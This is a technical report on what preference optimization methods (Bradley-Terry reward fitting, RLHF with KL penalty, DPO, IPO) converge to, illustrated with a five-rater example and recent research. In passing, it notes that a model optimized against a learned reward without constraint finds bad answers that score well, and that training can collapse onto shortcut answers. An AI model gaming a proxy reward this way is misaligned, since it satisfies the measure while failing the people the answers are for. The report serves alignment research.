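# What preference optimization algorithms converge to, and whether reaching it is good for alignment

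## Preference data, policies and what a convergence theorem promises

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind raters pick. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Developers rely on these methods to make models helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests, so the methods are a large part of practical AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value.

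Many preference optimization algorithms have convergence theorems, which show that the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to a particular mathematical object, given enough comparisons or updates. Depending on the algorithm, this object is the set of scores that best fits the comparisons, a model that earns high scores while staying near its starting point, or a model that no rival beats in more than half of comparisons. Training might reach any of these and still produce a model that behaves badly, or produce one that behaves well long before getting there. The reasons involve where the comparisons come from and what exactly the theorems guarantee.

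### How comparisons train a model

A language model trained only on web text continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. It then used raters' comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number for any answer. Finally, the main model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the kinds of answers that scored highly more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

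Most large developers buy their comparisons from specialist firms. Lambert says a small contract costs around $500,000 and brings weekly batches over about six weeks, and that the buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early ones. Raters often mark how much better one answer is on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a judgement from another AI model costs less than a cent, so much of the data now comes from AI models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased.

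A label shows only which of two answers the rater preferred, so the winning answer may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other. Labels also reflect the raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings, and agreement with what the user already believes. An algorithm that fits the labels perfectly fits these biases too.

### Where preference training stands in 2026

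Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check alongside preference training. Typical checks are whether a mathematical answer matches or whether code passes its tests, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that training on such tasks, or on tasks graded against a written rubric, is now a standard stage. Some developers use only program-checkable tasks for reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training set allowed an unambiguous check, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal.

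No such check exists for advice, essays or tactful refusals, so developers still use preferences for these. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training on both kinds of signal at once, where either a checking program or a reward model scores each answer. NVIDIA then trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF, and trained the final model to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. This teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of matching and 30% in the second.

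Some developers are moving away from the classical reward model, which outputs only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which also writes out a judgement. NVIDIA trained it on human preference data and cited evidence that generative reward models generalize better than classical ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped the classical reward model altogether for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained grades answers against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations.

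The textbook pipeline, which fits one score to many human choices, is no longer the only way to train on what people like. The theory still applies, because the mathematics doesn't require human raters. It works equally well with a table of an AI judge's choices, though the result is then only as good as the judge.

### The objects in the theorems

Suppose we have one prompt with only a handful of possible answers. A *policy*, π, is a model's probability distribution over these answers. If π(A) = 0.7, the model gives answer A seven times in ten. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the policy that preference training starts from, usually that of a model already trained on example answers.

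Each entry of the *preference matrix* P, written P(i beats j), is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers answer i to answer j. An entry of 0.6 may mean that three raters in five firmly prefer i, or that every rater picks i six times in ten, and the matrix doesn't show which. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the methods it surveys take only this matrix as input.

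Preference data also depend on the *sampling distribution*, μ, from which the compared answers are drawn. How strong an answer looks can depend on which answers it is compared with, and current practice varies a good deal. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compared every pair of answers that the model had written to a prompt. For the alignment teacher of Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA instead compared every answer with a fixed answer from an outside model, Google's Gemma 4.

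Two formulas recur throughout. The *logistic function*, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is about 0.88. The *Bradley-Terry model* is the assumption that each answer has a score r and that

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)).

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A 60–40 preference corresponds to a difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

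The *KL divergence* measures how far a policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], summed over the answers y.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over three answers, a policy that always gives the same one of them has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10. If the reference never gives some answer, a policy that sometimes does has an infinite divergence. Training usually maximizes the average reward minus τ times this divergence, where τ is called the *KL coefficient*. The penalty is there because a learned reward is only a stand-in for quality, and a model trained to maximize it without a constraint finds bad answers that score well. A larger τ keeps the model closer to the reference. Notation varies between papers. Lambert writes β for this coefficient, while Halpern and colleagues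 write β for its inverse, so in their notation a larger β lets the model move further from the reference.

### Five raters and three answers

This report uses one small example throughout, adapted from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025). In the paper, five people rank three colours; here, five raters rank three answers, A, B and C. Two raters rank them A, C, B, and the other three rank them B, A, C. Except in the last column, which is explained below, each cell of the table gives the probability that the answer on the left beats the answer at the top. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie.

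| | A | B | C | Borda score (uniform sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.633 |
| **B** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| **C** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

B beats both A and C by 60 to 40. That makes B the *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other answer in a one-on-one majority vote. Some groups of raters have no Condorcet winner. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

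The *Borda score* of an answer is its average win rate against answers drawn from the sampling distribution. When all three answers are equally likely to be sampled, A scores (0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0)/3, or 0.633, and B scores (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3, or 0.567. A scores higher even though a majority of raters prefers B to A. This happens because three raters rank B first but two rank it last, while every rater prefers A to C.

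This lead depends on how often C appears among the sampled answers. A's win rate is 0.1 lower than B's when the opponent is A or B, and 0.4 higher when the opponent is C. A therefore has the higher Borda score exactly when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Below that share, B has the higher score, even though the raters' preferences are the same. B is the Condorcet winner however the answers are sampled.

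Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a model should answer B here because the majority prefers it. One could also defend A as the compromise. The targets of the common algorithms also differ in this case.

### Target, rate and assumptions

A typical convergence theorem, in simplified form, is that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then scores fitted to n random comparisons approach the raters' true scores, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem has three parts. The *target* is whatever the fitted scores approach. The *rate* is 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The *assumption* that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model justifies calling the target the raters' "true scores".

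The five raters' preferences violate that assumption. B beats A and C by the same margin, so the model has to give A and C equal scores, about 0.41 below B's. It then predicts an even split between A and C, though all five raters prefer A. A fitting procedure run on these raters' choices still converges to definite scores, at much the same rate, but they aren't anyone's true scores.

Names in this literature can suggest more than the mathematics proves. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a game in which two policies compete for raters' votes. It interprets the game's equilibrium as "the aligned policy" because no rival does better against that policy than the policy does against itself. The mathematics establishes this property, but calling the policy aligned also requires the premise that the votes reflect what is good. This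 report argues against that step near the end, after discussing the targets themselves. Convergence rates also need care when algorithms are compared, because some count preference comparisons and others count updates to the model.

It also matters what kind of target a theorem concerns. A *minimizer* of a loss is a policy, or a set of scores, that makes some measure of error as low as possible. A *fixed point* is a policy that an update rule leaves unchanged. In an *equilibrium* of a two-player game, each player has chosen a policy and neither could do better by switching while the other stays put. The same policy often meets all three definitions, but it can meet one without meeting the others.

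Suppose an update rule multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose also that every rater prefers A to C, but the model starts out always answering C. Answers A and B then have probability zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so the model keeps answering C. This policy is a fixed point, but it is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to A would win every comparison. If A had any positive probability at the start, the rule would move the model away from C. A proof that a good policy is a fixed point therefore doesn't show that training will reach it.

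Updates can also circle a point without settling on it. The average of all the policies so far may then converge while the current policy keeps changing. Cai and colleagues therefore separate results about the average from results about the last policy, which is normally the one a developer releases.

Finally, many theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where every entry of P is known exactly. A real dataset contains only a handful of draws for each entry. If 25 raters drawn at random from the example's population compare A with B, there is about a 15% chance that most of them pick A, even though most of the population prefers B. With 100 draws the chance falls below 2%. But at a dollar a label, 100 draws for each of the three pairs cost $300 for a single prompt, and close to $10 million for the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model. Developers instead collect few labels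 per comparison and rely on the network to generalize to answers, prompts and people absent from the data. Halpern and colleagues deliberately exclude this generalization when they analyse the infinite-data limit, where each answer can receive any score independently of the others.

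## The Bradley-Terry optimum: the scores that best fit the comparisons

Reward models for language models are based on a method for rating chess players. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

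Zermelo gave each player a positive strength γ and assumed that player i beats player j with probability γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). If we write each strength as γ = e^r, this probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model. The best-fitting scores are those that make the observed results as probable as possible. If answer i beat answer j in w_ij comparisons, these scores maximize the *log-likelihood*

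ℓ(r) = Σ w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j), summed over all ordered pairs of answers.

The maximum is the Bradley-Terry optimum. Developers train a classical reward model on the same formula, but a neural network computes the scores from the text of the prompt and answer. We start with the case where each answer has its own free score, because the mathematics is easiest to follow.

### When a best fit exists

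The log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, but a maximum may not exist. If an answer has won every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the score grows without limit.

In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a finite optimum. For every way of splitting the answers into two groups, each group must contain an answer that has beaten an answer in the other group. The optimum is then finite and unique, except that we can add the same constant to every score. The five raters' choices meet this condition. Some raters prefer B to A, all prefer A to C, and some prefer C to B, so the wins form a loop through all three answers. The unanimous vote for A over C doesn't make the scores infinite, because C sometimes beats B.

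Real preference data usually fail Ford's condition if each answer's score is fitted separately. Fang and colleagues count about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, so a typical answer appears in only one comparison, which it either wins or loses. The scores can still be meaningful because one network computes them all, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar answers. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty such as (λ/2) Σ r_i² from the log-likelihood, which guarantees a unique finite optimum for any data.

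### Predicted wins equal observed wins

We can find the optimum by asking how the log-likelihood changes when we raise one score, r_i, slightly. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Each win of i over j therefore adds 1 − σ(r_i − r_j) to the slope, and each loss subtracts σ(r_i − r_j). If raters compared i and j a total of n_ij times, these terms add up to w_ij − n_ij σ(r_i − r_j). At the maximum the slope is zero for every answer, which gives the *first-order condition*:

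Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is the number of comparisons that answer i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted scores.

Suppose each of the five raters compares each pair once. Of the 15 comparisons, A wins 7, B wins 6 and C wins 2. We can set B's score to zero, since only differences matter. Dividing the conditions for A and B by five gives

σ(r_A) + σ(r_A − r_C) = 1.4

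σ(−r_A) + σ(−r_C) = 1.2.

The condition for C adds nothing new, because the three win totals have to sum to 15. The solution is r_A ≈ 0.31 and r_C ≈ −1.24, which gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.4 | 0.576 |
| A beats C | 1.0 | 0.824 |
| B beats C | 0.6 | 0.776 |

The fitted probabilities for A add up to 1.4, as they should. For B they are 0.424 and 0.776, which add up to 1.2. A has the highest score, so the fitted model predicts that most raters prefer A to B, but three of the five prefer B.

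All three predictions are wrong by the same amount, 0.176, because the first-order condition requires each predicted win total to match the observed total. The model overpredicts A's wins against B, so it must underpredict A's wins against C by the same amount. This means it overpredicts C's wins against A, so it must underpredict C's wins against B by the same amount.

The fit depends only on the win totals and on how often raters compared each pair. Hamilton and colleagues show how different results can share the same totals. If answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, reversing all three results still leaves each answer with one win and one loss.

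Suppose instead that two raters rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. Now A beats B by three to two and C by four to one, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the win totals are again 7, 6 and 2, so an algorithm that converges to the Bradley-Terry optimum gives this group the same scores as the earlier one, where the majority prefers B to A.

### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

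Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank answers in order of Borda score when raters compare every pair equally often. The first-order condition gives a short proof. Let g(t) be the predicted win rate of an answer with score t against an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution μ:

g(t) = Σ_j μ(j) σ(t − r_j).

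The function g(t) always increases with t. The first-order condition makes g(r_i) equal to the actual average win rate of answer i, which is its Borda score. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

The proof works whenever both answers in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, uniform or not, provided we also use that distribution to calculate the Borda scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that predicted and actual win rates are equal in this more general setting. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem also covers fits with the penalty on large scores, so under uniform comparisons that penalty can't reverse the ranking of A and B.

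RLHF without a KL penalty therefore picks the answer with the highest Borda score, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. With a penalty, the result also depends on the sizes of the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores, which the theorem doesn't determine. A Borda score measures how often raters prefer an answer, not how much they benefit from it, so the top answer may not be the one with the highest average benefit.

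### When scores can represent preferences exactly

A preference matrix has an exact Bradley-Terry representation if some set of finite scores reproduces every entry. One test, which Hamilton and colleagues call the product rule, looks at each set of three answers and multiplies the probabilities around the loop in both directions:

P(i beats j) × P(j beats k) × P(k beats i) = P(i beats k) × P(k beats j) × P(j beats i).

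In the five-rater example, the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0 = 0. The opposite loop gives 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two products differ, so the comparisons fail the test.

Failure is unsurprising because a preference matrix for n answers has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the model has only n − 1 free scores. For ten answers, that's 45 entries and 9 scores.

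The model can't fit the five raters' preferences exactly because of the strength of their majorities, even though they have no rock-paper-scissors cycle, which writers often use to explain the model's limits. Fang and colleagues explain that all the standard models based on score differences satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i must beat k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. B beats A and every rater prefers A to C, so B would have to beat C unanimously, but B beats C only 60% of the time. Replacing the logistic function with another curve, such as the normal curve in the Thurstone-Mosteller model, wouldn't solve this.

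Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, approach the question from the way a dataset comes about. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winning answer comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answer comes independently from another, p₋. They prove that the resulting preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores

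r(y) = log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)].

Conversely, for any preferences that fit the model, some process of this kind would produce the same preference probabilities.

A developer can therefore make the Bradley-Terry assumption true by design, for instance by always taking the winner from a strong model and the loser from a weak one. The resulting scores reproduce the labels, but they measure only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer. If the strong model uses more bullet points, then bullet points earn a higher score whether or not they help anyone.

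Some common ways of making preference data break the independence condition, such as creating the winning answer by editing the losing one. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

### The best fit when no exact one exists

When no scores reproduce the preferences exactly, the optimum is the closest approximation in a particular sense. If a share p of raters prefers i to j and the scores predict q, the KL divergence for that pair is

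p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus the average of these divergences, weighted by how often raters compared each pair. Minimizing the loss therefore gives a *KL projection* of the true preferences onto the set of preferences that the model can express.

With equal weights, the divergences for the five-rater optimum add up to 0.333. Scores that give A and C the same value, 0.41 below B, fail to match the comparisons only for A against C, but the divergence for that pair is 0.693, so the overall fit is much worse.

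The ranking of A above B is a closer call. If A and B must have equal scores, the lowest possible total divergence is 0.348, only about 5% above the optimum. If a developer collects 25 random labels for each pair, there is about a 16% chance that sampling noise reverses the ranking, because B wins more comparisons than A and so gets the higher score.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result in a simulation with 16 items. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that fits the Bradley-Terry model and one that doesn't. They then trained small neural networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. With more comparisons, the learned scores' typical error relative to the best-fitting scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the preferences that fit the model and from 0.25 to 0.07 for those that don't.

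With the most data, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct and 6.6 points when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, more comparisons still brought the scores as close to their target as when it was correct, but much of the remaining error in the predictions came from the model itself.

### Changing the pairs changes the scores

Since the weights depend on how often raters compare each pair, a developer can change the optimum without anyone's preferences changing. Munos and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the Bradley-Terry model fails to fit. Suppose the fitted scores mispredict how often answer y beats answer z. If raters then compare y with z more often, the error on this pair gets more weight, and y's predicted average win rate no longer matches its actual one. The old scores now violate the first-order condition,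 so the optimum has to move. If the model fits exactly, there is no error to magnify and the scores stay the same.

The next table shows the effect on the five raters, with B's score always set to zero.

| Comparisons collected | Score of A | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.31 | −1.24 | A, B, C |
| Answers drawn 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | −0.21 | −1.49 | B, A, C |
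| Only B with A, and B with C | −0.41 | −0.41 | B, then A and C tied |
| Only C with A, and C with B | no finite limit | −0.41 | A, B, C |

As a language model improves, it writes fewer bad answers, so fewer of them appear in new comparisons. Going from uniform sampling to 10% C resembles this change, and it takes C below the one-fifth share that A needs to stay ahead of B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize this dependence on C as a failure of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. With only A and B available, the fit ranks B first, but adding enough C puts A on top.

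The most worrying case is the one where raters compare only B with A and B with C. Two free scores can reproduce those two probabilities exactly, so nothing in the data shows that the scores are wrong about A and C. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons of the same two kinds wouldn't reveal the mistake either, so a developer has to collect comparisons between A and C to find it.

Munos and colleagues suggest learning a *preference model* instead, which takes both answers as input and predicts which one wins. Such a model can learn each entry of the preference matrix separately, which they argue makes it much less sensitive to the sampling distribution. Its output isn't a ranking, though, and the developer still needs a rule for turning it into a policy.

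The choice of training data also matters on real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on HH-RLHF and 75% for one trained on another safety-focused dataset. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labelling, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from which answers were paired.

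### What a fast solver guarantees

Zermelo also supplied a method for calculating the optimum. It rearranges the first-order condition into an update for each strength:

new γ_i = (number of wins by i) / Σ_j [n_ij/(γ_i + γ_j)].

If the data meet Ford's condition, repeating this update from any positive starting strengths converges to the optimum, and the likelihood rises along the way.

If the strengths for the five-rater data start out equal, the first pass makes them proportional to the win totals of 7, 6 and 2, which already gives the Borda ranking. A's score relative to B is 0.15 after the first pass and 0.23, 0.26 and 0.28 after the next three, and it converges to 0.31. A faster solver would reach 0.31 sooner but would rank the same answer first.

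Zermelo's method can be slow on larger problems. In 2023 the physicist Mark Newman proposed a different rearrangement of the same condition:

new γ_i = Σ_j [w_ij γ_j/(γ_i + γ_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji/(γ_i + γ_j)].

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) explains when Newman's method is faster than Zermelo's. It measures how much of the error remains after each pass once the strengths are close to the optimum. In one simulation with 500 items, each pass left about 85% of the error with Zermelo's method and only 15% with Newman's. At those rates, cutting the error by a factor of a million takes about 85 passes with Zermelo's method and 8 with Newman's.

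The speed of Newman's method depends on updating the strengths one at a time, using the latest values of the others. If a program updates them all at once, the method may not converge. Han and colleagues show this with 20 items arranged in a ring, where each item beats the next and the last beats the first. Updating all the strengths at once drives them away from the optimum, although updating them in turn still converges to it.

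These guarantees apply when each item has its own free strength. A reward model's loss is generally not convex in the weights of its neural network, so training may not reach the best fit.

Even with free strengths, finding the optimum is no evidence that the scores are meaningful. Han and colleagues note that data like the ring are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, and they question whether the optimum is worth finding in such cases. If the strengths move away from the optimum, a developer can at least notice that the data don't fit the model. Updating the strengths one at a time removes this warning, because the solver quickly returns scores even for items that have no sensible ranking.

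## The KL-regularized optimum: the reference model reweighted by reward or win rate

After a developer fits reward scores to the comparisons, RLHF trains a policy to maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty. The exact solution is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the weight on the KL penalty, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. DPO has the same solution under ideal conditions. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a later method, has a solution of the same form but with win rates in place of rewards.

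### Deriving the formula

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The proposed solution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π\*:

r(y) = τ log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ log Z.

If we substitute this into J, the reference policy cancels and we get

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π\*).

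The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar proof. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same identity to whole rollouts, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

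*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. At the maximum, r(y) − τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for all answers. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer where this quantity is lower to one where it is higher would improve the objective.

The identity also shows how far a partly trained policy is from the target. If the objective is 0.01 below its maximum, the divergence from π\* is 0.01/τ, which is 0.01 when τ = 1 but 1.0 when τ = 0.01. So when τ is small, the objective can be close to its maximum while the model still answers quite differently from the target. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures convergence by the distance to the target policy for a related reason, which is that a policy can have a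 high average reward even if it has collapsed onto a few answers.

### What the reference and τ each contribute

Dividing the formula for answer i by the formula for answer j removes Z:

π\*(i)/π\*(j) = [π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)] × exp[(r(i) − r(j))/τ].

The odds between two answers are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap. For the five raters, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.31 for A (0.305 before further rounding), 0 for B and −1.24 for C. With a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, the targets are:

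| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | less than 0.000001 |

At τ = 1, the odds of A over B are 1.36 to 1, matching the fitted probability of 0.576 that A beats B. Dividing τ by ten raises these odds to the tenth power, which makes them about 21 to 1. The model then answers A 95% of the time, though three of the five raters prefer B to A.

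With a different reference policy, B could remain more likely than A. The reference policy would have to give B more than 1.36 times as often as A at τ = 1, and more than 21 times as often at τ = 0.1. For real answers, its odds can be much more lopsided. If two answers are 200 words long and each word of the first is 5% less likely than the corresponding word of the second, the first answer is about 28,000 times less likely overall. At τ = 0.1, it needs a reward 1.03 higher to become equally likely, which means that about 74% of raters would have to prefer it. An answer that the reference policy never gives will still have zero probability, however large its finite reward.

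As τ grows, the target approaches the reference policy. As τ shrinks towards zero, the target puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, and tied answers keep their relative odds from the reference policy. When τ is exactly zero, any split between the tied answers is optimal, so the training process determines which split the model reaches. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses training by small gradient steps on problems that several strategies can solve, and finds that without the KL term, the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If two equally good strategies began at 60% and 40%, shrinking τ towards zero would preserve that split, while training with τ = 0 would remove the second strategy.

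With a small positive τ, the penalty for collapsing is weak. In the five-rater example at τ = 0.1, a model that always answers A scores only 0.005 below the maximum, compared with 0.67 below it at τ = 1. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning, describes the same weakness in real training. The divergence penalizes a model for giving answers that the reference policy rarely gives, but penalizes it little for dropping answers that the reference policy does give, so the model can settle on a few "shortcut" answers. In a stress test with the coefficient raised to 1.0, the penalty discouraged all changes alike. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the reward term, which always favours concentration, so the KL term only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward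 by the outcome's probability, which removes the need for a KL term to prevent collapse.

### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/τ) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior.

This is literally true in one of their examples, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At τ = 1, exp(r) is that probability, so the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.3. At τ = 0.1, these weights are raised to the tenth power, giving 0.35 and 0.000006, as if each text had to pass ten independent checks.

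One can sample from the target without training by drawing answers from the reference policy and keeping each with probability exp[(r − r_max)/τ], where r is its reward and r_max is the highest reward. For the five raters at τ = 0.1, this takes about three draws per kept answer. For a real model it could take millions, because the best answers may be very rare. Training avoids these repeated draws by doing the computation in advance.

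Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the KL term belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Someone who asks for several story ideas would keep getting the same one. The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can go wrong, and a convergence theorem covers only the approximation.

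The analogy to Bayesian inference is weaker for Bradley-Terry scores. In ordinary Bayesian inference, more evidence makes the posterior sharper. In RLHF, ten times as many comparisons make the scores more accurate, but the target's sharpness still depends on the τ the developer picks. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing such settings. They also don't explain the experimental finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training. The formula for the target may partly explain it. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, the target's reward gain is exactly proportional to the square root of its divergence as τ varies. But training at one fixed τ need not pass through the targets for other values of τ.

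Reaching the KL-regularized optimum isn't clearly better than stopping on the way to it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had moved a certain distance from the reference. At the same divergence, the penalty could produce a higher reward model score than early stopping, but not a higher true reward.

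### How DPO reaches the same target

The formula also works in reverse. For any policy π that gives every answer some probability, the reward

r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant

makes π the optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to avoid training a reward model. The constant is τ log Z, and Z is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to add up. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. If y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one, the DPO loss for a comparison is

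−log σ(τ log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − τ log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

A developer can calculate this from the probabilities that the two models assign to the two answers. Training lowers the average loss by making winning answers more likely, relative to the reference policy, than losing ones.

Like RLHF, DPO fits Bradley-Terry scores, but it represents them through the policy. Each policy corresponds to one set of scores, up to a constant for each prompt, and its DPO loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss of those scores. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is therefore the one RLHF would reach using the best-fitting scores.

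The original argument assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two targets agree even when they don't, as long as a finite best fit exists. The five raters' preferences have such a fit, so at τ = 0.1 DPO's target also answers A 95% of the time. DPO shares the weaknesses of the fitted scores, including their dependence on which pairs the raters compare. The equivalence also requires a model flexible enough to represent the target, and it requires training that finds the lowest loss. These conditions often fail in practice.

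### Replacing the reward with a win rate

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also propose a family of objectives, called ΨPO, that use the preference probabilities directly. A ΨPO method maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here the policy writes y, the opponent y′ comes from the sampling distribution μ, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. Averaging over the opponents gives each answer a single number,

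g(y) = Σ μ(y′) Ψ(P(y beats y′)), summed over the opponents y′.

This number takes the place of the reward, so the earlier derivation gives a target proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ).

Ψ can be the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)]. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so g equals r minus a constant and the target is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The targets differ in the example of the five raters. All five prefer A to C, so the log-odds are infinite and the ΨPO target puts all its probability on A for any τ, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a finite score.

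IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so g(y) is the answer's average win rate, or Borda score. For the five raters, with uniform sampling, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the IPO target policy gives A a probability of 0.65, B 0.33 and C 0.02.

Like DPO, IPO learns directly from comparisons. Its loss for each one is

(log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ))².

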